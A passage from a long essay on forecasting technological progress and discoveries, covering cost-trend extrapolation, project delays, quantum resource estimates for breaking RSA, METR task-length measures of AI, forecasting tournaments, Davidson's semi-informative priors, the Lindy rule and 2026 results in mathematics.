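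How badly do such forecasts miss? Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, took price records for 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and pretended to stand at each year in the past. They extended the trend of the last few years, usually five yearly changes, and compared more than 6,000 of these forecasts with what happened. Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift, and in its simplest form the expected squared error is

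Ξ(τ) = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and the unit is the technology's year-to-year variance. The τ term reflects random shocks, which accumulate over time. The τ²/m term reflects the error in estimating the trend from a short history, which grows with every year of extrapolation. With five yearly changes, the typical error is about 1.5 times the usual annual fluctuation after one year and about 7.7 times after ten.

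Whether that is tolerable depends on how fast the trend runs compared with its noise. Transistor prices fell by about 39 percent a year over 38 years. Putting Farmer and Lafond's estimates for transistors into the formula gives an expected fall of about 150-fold over ten years, with a typical error of a factor of 2.4 either way, which is less than two years of progress. Aluminum got cheaper by only about 2 percent a year, and the same calculation gives an error of roughly fifteen years of progress, so a date forecast from a slow, noisy trend is nearly useless even when the trend is real.

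The true errors are somewhat larger than the simple formula gives, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. There is also a selection problem, because Farmer and Lafond dropped the 13 of their original 66 technologies whose costs had not clearly improved, which a forecaster can do only in hindsight. Nuclear electricity was one of the 13. Nuclear power and solar cells both came into practical use in the late 1950s, but by 2013 the price of solar modules had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, while the cost of nuclear electricity had generally doubled or tripled.

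### Allowing for delay

For decades, official forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three. Errors in that direction are normal for large projects. The Danish economist Bent Flyvbjerg has collected records of more than 16,000 projects, and in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), written with Dan Gardner, he reports that only 8.5 percent met both their budget and their schedule. The average cost overrun was 120 percent for nuclear power plants, 73 percent for information technology and 1 percent for solar power. The worst 18 percent or so of the information technology projects had an average overrun of 447 percent.

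Flyvbjerg recommends looking at how similar projects turned out before considering the project's own plan. A solar farm repeats one small unit thousands of times, so its builders learn quickly. The first quantum computer able to break codes would probably be more like a nuclear reactor, which is a single huge object with few predecessors.

Flyvbjerg's percentages should be used to correct only plans. A measured trend already includes past delays, so stretching it by those percentages would count the delays twice. A project can also go over budget without running late. The atomic bomb cost about fifteen times what the Academy's committee had expected, but it arrived roughly when the committee had said it might because the government paid the difference.

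People who have to defend against a hazard, such as those protecting records that must stay secret for twenty years, should also plan for the early end of the forecast range. The likeliest date is more useful to a builder who wants to know when to expect a product. Allowing for delay should extend the late end of the range without moving the early end much.

### Quantum attacks on RSA

Breaking RSA-2048 requires a quantum computer with enough qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. Physical qubits are noisy, so a useful machine has to combine many of them into each reliable "logical" qubit. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that it would take 20 million noisy qubits. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, cut that estimate to fewer than a million noisy qubits running for less than a week.

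Both papers assume the same hardware: a flat grid in which each qubit interacts only with its neighbors, one error per thousand operations, a basic cycle of one microsecond, and a control system that reacts within ten microseconds. The fall is therefore due entirely to better methods. A factor of twenty is 4.3 doublings, so a forecaster in 2019 who correctly predicted that hardware would double every year would still have put the date more than four years too late.

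The saving came from several ideas. Researchers had widely assumed that factoring an *n*-bit number takes at least *n* logical qubits, because the arithmetic seemed to need a register as long as the number. In 2024 Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher avoided this by working with remainders after division by many small primes and keeping only an approximate total. Their method needs a little over half as many logical qubits as the number has bits, but it uses about 2 trillion of the most resource-intensive basic operations, compared with 3 billion in the 2019 design. Gidney reduced that 2 trillion more than a hundredfold, and added a denser way to store idle qubits and a less resource-intensive way to prepare the special states that some operations use up.

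Much of the reduction in qubits came from allowing a longer running time. Twenty million qubits for eight hours is 160 million qubit-hours, and a million qubits for a full week is 168 million. The change helps an attacker, because nobody has a large enough machine, and waiting a week is easy.

The 2019 design was already a complete description of an attack, so the later ideas helped but weren't necessary, and they don't change the label. They do change the forecast, because the requirement halved about every 17 months between the two papers. If that continued while hardware doubled every year, a thousandfold gap would close in a little under six years instead of ten. Two papers are weak evidence of a trend, and the requirement cannot keep falling forever, but it was also falling before 2019. The 2019 design needed about a hundredth of the combined size and running time of comparable earlier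 ones. A forecast that holds the requirement fixed will tend to predict too late a date.

The estimated number of qubits needed kept falling after 2025. In February 2026, researchers at Iceberg Quantum published a design, *The Pinnacle Architecture*, that would need fewer than 100,000 qubits at the same error rate. It relies on error-correcting codes that connect distant qubits, which the flat grid does not allow. The design therefore needs fewer qubits but harder wiring, and a plot of qubit numbers alone would not show the added difficulty.

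Hardware counts can mislead in the same way. IBM's largest chip went from 127 qubits in 2021 to 1,121 in 2023, doubling about every eight months. At that pace, a chip would reach a million qubits around 2030. But IBM then stopped pursuing higher counts and turned to chips with 133 and later 156 qubits and lower error rates, because a large number of poor qubits is of little use. A better measure would count only qubits that meet all the assumptions together, and by that measure no machine built so far is near any of these designs.

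Recht's favorite measure, the largest number anyone has factored on a quantum computer, can instead understate progress. A machine needs most of its error-correcting apparatus before it can reliably factor even fairly small numbers, so the record could stay at 15 for years and then jump.

### Task length as a measure of AI

For AI, many forecasters follow the *time horizon*, a measure published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed it. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve of the agent's success against human time. The time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed 50 percent of the time.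 A stricter version uses 80 percent.

The number describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human times are those of a capable newcomer, such as a contractor who has never seen the project. Unlike most paid work, the tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

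The trend has been fast and, until lately, fairly steady. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. In January 2026, the best measured model could do five-hour tasks half the time. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By early March, METR had measured a newer model at about 12 hours, and Cotra already thought the forecast was much too low.

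In spring 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts, the public and superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts), asked for forecasts of the stricter version, the 80 percent horizon. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results. The best 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast for the best figure by the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

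The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours is almost exactly what a doubling every seven months would give, so they seem to have followed the old trend for the near term. Eight hours was 2.4 doublings away in April, or about 17 months at the same pace, so the trend would reach it in the autumn of 2027. The median expert instead said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028, so both groups may have expected a slowdown.

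After May, the measure became less reliable. METR warns that its older set of tasks gives unreliable results above 16 hours. The set that METR (2026) introduced in January had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only five had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, it could not put an upper limit on the model's ability, though it judged the advance to be roughly on trend.

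Higher figures have circulated since. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites 26.7 hours at 80 percent for 1 September. That number comes from converting scores on a general index of AI capability into METR's units, not from running METR's tasks. It would mean just over three doublings in the four months after the May result. Either progress sped up enormously or the conversion is inaccurate, and the second seems more likely. The May figure is a safer basis for forecasts, though it is seven months old and the field moves fast.

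*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the trend depends on METR's choices by reworking the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons were less stable, and one plausible systematic error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about eight months at the older pace, which is tolerable in a forecast of several years.

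Multiplying the length of task an AI can do by ten is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the more general argument that no scale for AI ability has steps of equal size. A straight line on such a scale may therefore reflect the tests more than the abilities of the AI systems.

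### A measure that stands in for the hazard

A larger difficulty with METR's measure is that nobody has derived the task length at which an AI system becomes able to cause a catastrophe, whereas the qubit count needed to break RSA follows from a design. Suppose the threshold is a month of human work, about 167 hours. Reaching it from METR's figure of five hours in January 2026 would take about five doublings. That is about three years if the task length doubles every seven months, or about twenty months if it doubles every four, the rate given in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the one-month threshold is a guess, and a different guess could change the forecast by years.

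Results from real work are more modest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) describes how the company's own staff use AI agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen 2026) reports from that paper that agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided and failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involved in running models. Naam's comparison implies that OpenAI's agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about 9 minutes. These numbers can all be right if success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, so that agents finish nearly half of the long tasks but still fail one in five of the short ones.

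The evidence supports the claim that the famous charts overstate how reliably agents do messy work, which is narrower than Naam's conclusion that the charts badly mislead. Critics have objected that some of the tasks staff hand over may be impossible, and that Anthropic's models, for which there is less public data, may be well ahead. But other tests also support the narrower claim. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard for an employee.

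METR has also moved toward such work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, though METR now rates newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below" a year earlier.

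The right figure depends on the harm. METR's older tasks are a fairly close stand-in for breaking into computers, since an exploit either works or fails. An attacker can also try a hundred times and needs only one success, so even the 50 percent horizon may be too strict. But one blunder could end a plan that has to stay hidden for months, so a forecaster would want reliability near 99 percent over long, messy work. METR does not report that figure because measuring it would take many more tasks.

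Trends can also accelerate. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of its measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check a model's answers and the model can be trained on the correct ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. If it is right, and if the speed-up comes mostly from AI doing research, the doubling time is shrinking and the simple formula will give dates that are too late.

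### How forecasters did in 2022

The one good test of human forecasts against trend extrapolation is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

On AI, both groups expected too little. Four questions asked about scores on well-known benchmarks or about gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had put on what happened:

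| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people expected too much of climate technology. The median superforecaster thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert thought $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tons that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 320,000 and the median expert 600,000.

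Correcting every forecast for optimism would therefore have improved the climate forecasts and made the AI forecasts worse. One likely reason is that cheap hydrogen and carbon capture depend on building plants, which run late like the projects Flyvbjerg studied, while a benchmark score can jump when a company trains a new model. Before correcting for delay, a forecaster should ask how much of the remaining work is construction.

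Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than the individual ones, but there was still no evidence that it beat the rule. Part of the explanation is that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen. Even so, anyone who departs from a trend should be able to say what will change it. Forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so the tournament's results don't show whose estimates of catastrophe to trust.

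### When an idea was missing after all

The most serious mistake is to extend a trend toward a goal without noticing that a gap in understanding blocks it. Fusion power is the classic case. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted at a conference in Geneva that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. The project looked like engineering because physicists knew the reaction and knew they had to make the fuel hotter and denser and hold it longer in a magnetic field.

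But through the 1950s and most of the 1960s, the hot gas leaked out of their machines far faster than the standard theory predicted, and nobody could fully explain why. Building a bigger machine of the same kind might not have solved the problem. The first convincing improvement came in 1968, when Soviet physicists reported much better results from the tokamak, a ring-shaped device with its own arrangement of magnetic fields. The next year, a British team took its own instruments to Moscow and confirmed the results. Performance then improved quickly for decades, but Bhabha's forecast still failed, and no fusion plant supplies power to a grid today.

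A later delay in fusion had a more ordinary cause. The National Ignition Facility in California set 2012 as its target for getting more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers put in, and its computer models indicated that it would succeed. It did so in December 2022, after years of refining the lasers and their aim, the pellets and the models, none of which required a new principle.

The leaking gas was a recurring problem, like the one with the Classical Super, so a forecaster in 1960 could have given the trend line less weight. Someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a necessary idea is missing can give the trend's dates at most 80 percent of the probability. The rest depends on when somebody has the idea, which can't be predicted from a doubling time.

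## Forecasting a discovery nobody has made

We cannot use a doubling time to predict when someone will make a discovery, and two philosophers have argued that no other method would work either. Karl Popper made the case in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against Karl Marx and others who believed they had found the laws of history. As McDonough (2021) sets out the argument in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's “Historicism”*, the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict that growth by scientific methods because "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". Nobody can therefore predict the course of history, and a science of history modeled on physics is impossible. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outrun the food supply and could not have known what farmers would later learn about growing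 more food.

Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that no one could have predicted the invention of the wheel without describing a wheel, and so inventing it. The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* lists "radical conceptual innovation" as one of four reasons he thought human affairs were unpredictable, along with choices people have not yet made, the game-like character of social life and chance.

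### What the objection still rules out

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* argues that Popper's key premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever nobody knows yet, then nobody knows it yet. The essay compares this to a professor who tells students that they cannot know the answers to questions whose answers they do not know. The professor is right, but the exam may not contain any such questions. The essay also mentions, without relying on it, a reply more useful to forecasters, which is that some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a set.

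They could do this because a problem can be described by what its solution would do. "Someone will find a way to move heavy loads without dragging them" predicts what the wheel does without describing the wheel. Szilard could say in 1934 that he needed an element that absorbs one neutron and gives off two, years before anyone knew which element it was. Given such a description, a forecaster can ask how long people have worked on the problem, how many are working on it now and how long similar problems took to solve. An arrival rate is a modest prediction of the kind Popper and MacIntyre both left room for.

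The objection does rule out some forecasts. Nobody can estimate an arrival rate for a discovery that answers a question no one has asked, as X-rays did. Nor can anyone work out the side effects of an idea whose content is unknown. A forecaster might estimate when someone will factor large numbers quickly on ordinary computers, but not whether the same method will break other codes too. Where a rate can be estimated, it has to come from the record of other searches, because there is no plan to derive it from. The forecaster has to choose which searches to count.

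### Starting from years of failure

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) is the most careful attempt to turn a record of failure into a probability. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and who hears each year only how much effort went into it and that nobody has built AGI yet. He then asks how likely that person should think it is that AGI will be built by some later date.

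Laplace's rule of succession is the traditional way to forecast a discovery nobody has made. It treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumes that every value of that chance is equally likely at the outset. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). Davidson counted 64 failed years and got a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036. But in 1956 the same rule would have given a 50 percent chance of AGI within a year, which was unreasonably high.

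Davidson's repair is to choose the first year's chance deliberately. Call it *f*. The forecaster then reasons as if the record already held one success and 1/*f* − 1 failures before any work began. If *f* is 1/300, those are one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures, and after 70 real failures the chance for the next year is 1 in 370. The chance of failing for another fourteen years is

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 382/383 = 369/383

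because everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. In general, after *n* failed years, the chance of success within the next *m* is

*m* ÷ (1/*f* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

With *f* = 1/300, *n* = 70 and *m* = 14 (the years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2040), the result is 14/383, or about 3.7 percent.

That answer depends mostly on *f*. Davidson chose it by thinking about broad classes of technology, such as ambitious but feasible things that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and favored a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. Over that range, the chance by 2040 runs from 1.3 to 7.7 percent. Choosing 1/300 means assuming that a goal like this has an even chance of being reached within its first three centuries, which is a judgment about history that no measurement supports.

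The seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, a drop of about a fifth. Someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely in the next decade therefore cannot base that view mainly on the failures so far. In this model, they must already have expected AGI to take centuries when the work began.

The choice of trial also affects the estimate. Davidson also defined a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the computing power used for the largest systems. Both were growing quickly, so each calendar year contained more trials. The central estimate for 2036 was 4 percent with calendar years, 8 percent with researcher-years and 15 percent with computing power. To combine the models, Davidson gave each a starting weight, reserved 10 percent for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and shifted weight away from the models under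 which the failures were least likely. The result was 8 percent, and plausible inputs gave results from 1 to 18 percent.

A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Epoch AI's guide to the model, called the approach useless because no clear "first trial" exists to which one could assign a sensible probability. The objection to trials is fair, since AI research is not a series of separate attempts like coin tosses. Davidson answers that the model does not need trials, because its formula describes a spread of belief over how much total effort the goal will take, and a person can judge that spread directly. The mathematics therefore holds without trials, but *f* is still as much a guess as before.

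Davidson meant 3.7 percent as a starting point for forecasting AGI by 2040, not as the forecast itself. The person in isolation has never seen a language model, so a forecaster adds everything else that is known, which for AI in 2026 is a great deal. The method is more useful when little else is known.

### The Lindy rule

A simpler rule uses only the time that has already passed. Lindy's law, named after a New York delicatessen where comedians talked about how long shows would run, holds that what has lasted *t* years has a chance of

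*t* ÷ (*t* + *s*)

of lasting at least *s* more. The rule follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the whole span. If so, there is a one-in-four chance that at least three quarters of the span is over, which means that no more than a third of the time already elapsed remains. It also follows from treating every possible arrival rate as equally likely beforehand.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, applies the rule to AI. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017. Nine years have passed without an equally important successor, so the rule gives a 3/12, or 25 percent, chance of one within the next three years. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 percent in about five years. Alexander uses these figures to argue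 that needing a new paradigm would not delay powerful AI for long.

The rule also allows for a long wait, with a 50 percent chance that the next idea as important as the transformer takes more than nine years to arrive and a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 81.

Davidson's formula becomes the Lindy rule if *f* is set to 1, because that removes the imaginary failures before the starting date, which are the only difference between the two methods. For AGI, counting from 1956, the Lindy rule gives a probability of 14/84, or about 17 percent, by 2040, while Davidson's central choice of *f* gives 3.7 percent. The Lindy rule suits kinds of events that have happened before, because the field has already shown that it can produce them. For something that has never happened, it probably gives too high a probability.

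The rule's weak point is that it doesn't determine which past advance to count from. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the training method behind chatbots, in 2022, and models that reason at length before answering, in 2024. If the 2024 advance was as important as the transformer, the count should start there, and the 25 percent point comes in eight months, compared with about twenty years if only the multi-layer networks of 1967 count as a comparable step.

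The discovery may also have been made already without anyone recognizing it. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, the first product to make the transformer's importance obvious to the public. A forecaster looking for the next breakthrough in AI in 2019 could easily have missed the transformer, which was already two years old. Its successor might likewise be described in a paper from last year.

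Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that fields gain researchers as they grow, which tends to keep the time between advances about constant even if people pick the easy ideas first and later ones are harder to find. The number of AI researchers has grown very fast, and AI systems now help them, so he treats the Lindy figure as an upper bound on the wait. His argument does not establish that bound. The wait will be shorter if effort grows faster than difficulty, but no one has measured how fast difficulty grows for ideas of this size.

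### When several ideas are missing

Many chains have more than one conceptual link. Suppose that discoveries arrive at random moments at a steady average rate, and that each can be made only after the one before. The number made in a given period then follows the Poisson distribution. If the expected number is μ, the chances of at least one, two and three are

- one: 1 − e^(−μ)
- two: 1 − e^(−μ)(1 + μ)
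- three: 1 − e^(−μ)(1 + μ + μ²/2)

At a rate of one discovery every eight years, the expected number in five years is 0.625. Tripling the rate raises the expected number to 1.875. The table gives these two cases and two others.

| Average wait per discovery | At least one in 5 years | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 years | 27% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 8 years | 46% | 13% | 3% |
| 4 years | 71% | 36% | 13% |
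| 2 years 8 months | 85% | 56% | 29% |

A faster rate of discovery matters much more when several ideas are missing. Cutting the average wait for a discovery from eight years to a third of that less than doubles the chance of a single discovery, but it multiplies the chance of three by about eleven. A forecaster who believes three ideas are missing should therefore put more effort into finding out whether research is speeding up than a forecaster who believes only one is missing.

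The rates in the table also depend on which advances count as landmarks and when the count begins. If the only landmarks since 2010 are deep learning and the transformer, there have been two in sixteen years, or one every eight. Adding the advances of 2022 and 2024 makes it one every four. But starting the count on the date of a discovery overstates the rate. If the count starts just after deep learning and includes only the transformer, the average wait is sixteen years. Depending on these choices, the chance of three more ideas within five years ranges from 0.4 to 13 percent, even if everyone agrees on the historical facts.

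Requiring the ideas to come in order is the pessimistic case. If three teams can look for the three ideas at the same time, each with an average wait of eight years, the chance that all three succeed within five years is 0.46 cubed, or about 10 percent, compared with 3 percent if the ideas must come in order. The number of ideas still missing is also uncertain. When Davidson modeled AGI as several goals, in parallel or in sequence, the chance of success in the early decades fell, but the chance of success by 2036 hardly changed, because by then an unknown number of the goals might already have been reached.

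A forecaster who is unsure of the rate should average the probabilities that each rate implies, rather than the rates themselves. Someone who gives equal weight to the eight-year wait and the tripled rate should put the chance of at least one discovery at 66 percent and of at least three at 16 percent. Averaging the two rates first would give 71 and 13 percent. Uncertainty about the rate makes both a long wait and a rapid series of discoveries more likely, because if the rate is high or low for one discovery, it is probably similar for the next.

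### Many small ideas or a few large ones

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population and found that the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, which was three weeks ago. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) open *The Singularity Has a Distribution* with this result because similar curves have reappeared in work on AI that improves AI. If each improvement speeds up the search for the next, the simplest equations also reach infinity on a definite date. Economists and AI researchers read that date as the point where the equations stop applying. Li and colleagues asked what happens to the date when progress comes from separate ideas found at random times.

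Li and colleagues' model starts from a level of software capability, which each new idea multiplies by a fixed factor. The wait for the next idea is random and memoryless, so a long wait so far does not mean that the idea is nearly due. Higher capability shortens the average wait, and the strength of this feedback never changes. The model also assumes that the waits are independent and that no idea lowers capability, and it leaves out shortages of computing power and data. Li and colleagues set the starting pace at roughly one doubling every 4.5 months, borrow the strength of the feedback from an earlier working paper, and state that the results are not forecasts of AI.

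They then vary only the size of the ideas. The times below are how long the model takes to reach its infinite point.

| Each idea multiplies capability by | Average time | Middle 90% of outcomes | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | practically none |
| 1.1 | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 2 | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
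| 10 | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

Large ideas widen the range because there are fewer waits to average out. If a goal needs *k* ideas of equal size with the same average wait for each, the typical error in the total wait is 1/√*k* of its average. The error is a tenth of the average for a hundred small ideas, because lucky and unlucky waits mostly cancel, but as large as the average for one large idea. In the model of Li and colleagues, the waits also shrink as capability grows, so the earliest ones make up most of the total. When each idea is worth a factor of ten, the first takes an average of about 15 months out of a total of 25.

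In this model, a field that depends on a few large ideas takes longer on average than one that depends on a hundred refinements, but it is also much more likely to get there within a year. Someone who hears that a hazard needs a big breakthrough should therefore expect a later date on average but give an early date more probability. The higher chance of early arrival depends somewhat on how the model sets the starting pace, as Li and colleagues point out, but the range of dates is wider relative to the average however that pace is set.

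If each idea doubles capability, then at every stage the average time remaining is 4.2 times the current average wait for an idea, and the middle 90 percent of outcomes runs from 2.1 to 7.1 times that wait. The range narrows in months as the waits get shorter, but it stays just as wide relative to the average time remaining.

All of this assumes that the strength of the feedback is known, but it isn't. Using a published range of estimates, Li and colleagues find a 74 percent chance that the feedback is strong enough for a runaway. If it is, the median time is about 17 months, with a 15 percent chance of more than five years and a 7 percent chance of more than ten. Uncertainty about the strength of the feedback therefore adds a much longer tail to the forecast than the luck of individual discoveries does.

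The modeler also has to choose what counts as one idea. Li and colleagues note that treating several waits as one larger idea generally breaks the memoryless assumption, so the modeler cannot simply recount the same history in bigger units. Raw counts are ambiguous too. The collection of mathematics that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 held 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day after someone found a sign error. Anyone measuring an arrival rate from that release would have to decide whether it contained 719 ideas, 372, or some much smaller number that mattered.

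### How the forecasts did in 2026

Mathematics gives an unusually clear test of forecasts about discoveries, because the problems have exact statements and a computer can check a proof. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven famous problems. Mathematicians had solved one of them before 2026. The experts on the LEAP panel gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the others by 2040.

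Two of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems were solved within three months in 2026. In September, OpenAI published an AI-written proof, checked in the proof language Lean, that the equations for three-dimensional fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Li and colleagues report that the Clay institute described the problem as apparently settled, but that the proof leaves open the case with no outside force. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out.

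The LEAP forecast was off on timing, because it implied that the event was unlikely to happen so early. Spread evenly over the years to 2040, a 60 percent chance comes to about 4 percentage points a year, and anyone who expected AI to keep improving would have put most of it in the later years. The event happening does not make the 60 percent itself wrong, since events with that chance should usually happen.

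The better-known forecast concerns the Riemann hypothesis itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades and regards the proof as an alarm, wrote that one week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035. The date appears to come from Metaculus, a website that pools predictions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces its chart from just before the announcement and notes that as recently as July the projection was in the 2040s. He cautions that many people on the site do not update their predictions, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

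If 2035 was the date by which a proof seemed as likely as not, a constant arrival rate would put about 8 percent on each year, so a proof in the first year would be surprising but not a serious forecasting failure. The July forecast was further off, since it implied about 4 percent a year and only 1 or 2 percent for the months until November. Forecasters who use their evidence well should not be able to guess which way they will revise next, and a projection that moves about a decade earlier in a few months suggests that many people were slow to take account of evidence they already had.

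The Lindy rule would have done far worse. After 167 years without a proof, it gives an even chance of waiting another 167 years, a 0.6 percent chance of a proof within the next year, and about a 0.07 percent chance of one within forty days. Asked about a window of that length, Claude answered 0.05 percent and called anything above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated.

The mistake was counting calendar years. For most of those 167 years, a few dozen people were thinking about the problem at any time, whereas in 2026 machines became able to try a great many approaches quickly. By Alpöge's own timeline, the work took about six weeks, from a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October to a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis on 16 November. Davidson's framework lets a forecaster choose the date from which failures count. Someone who had restarted the clock when AI began producing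 original research mathematics would have counted perhaps a year of failures, and the Lindy rule would then have given roughly even odds of success in the next year. That date is easy to choose in hindsight, but forecasters don't need hindsight to follow the general advice that old failures should lose most of their weight when the kind or amount of effort changes sharply.

On reflection, Claude decided that its largest error was a different one, failing to consider that somebody might be asking because the proof already existed. Outsiders sometimes learn of a discovery long after it happens, so any such forecast should include the probability that the discovery has already been made.

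Forecasters can overreact to these misses. Within a week of the announcement, traders on one prediction market raised the chance that P versus NP, another of the Clay problems, would be solved before 2028 from 5 percent to more than 50 percent. Mowshowitz thinks the old estimate was too low and the new one too high in the short run, since it included a 16 percent chance of a verified solution within 37 days. The Riemann forecast is also a selected case, because the early proof is the reason people are discussing it. A fair test would cover every open problem that had a forecast in January 2026, including those still unsolved, but no one has published such a count. Still, the misses are consistent with the 2022 tournament, where forecasters also underestimated AI.

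### Assumptions that depend on nobody having an idea

Some safeguards work only until someone makes a particular discovery. A code, for example, is safe because nobody knows a fast way to break it, and its designers usually cannot prove that no such way exists. The main evidence that such a safeguard is secure is that past attempts to defeat it have failed.

Two results from the autumn of 2026 show how such evidence can mislead. In October, the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a proof that refuted the 3SUM hypothesis. An internal Anthropic model had found the proof, and the two of them simplified and strengthened it. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A simple method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and for about three decades researchers had assumed that no method could reduce the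 exponent. They had used this assumption to argue that many other problems were also hard. The new method reduces the exponent to 1.9992. The same paper lowers the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995.

An exponent of 1.9992 saves less than 2 percent of the work for a list of a billion numbers, ignoring constant factors. Nothing in daily use becomes insecure. But every argument that assumed the exponent could not fall at all now needs another basis. Further reductions are possible, and nobody knows how large they might be.

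Anthropic's quantum attack on lattice problems is a similar case, but more is at stake because the replacements for RSA rely on such problems. The attack is also far from practical at the sizes in use. Before it appeared, a careful person could have cited specialists' years of failed attempts as evidence that these problems resist quantum computers. Those failures were real evidence, but only of what specialists could do with the tools of the time.

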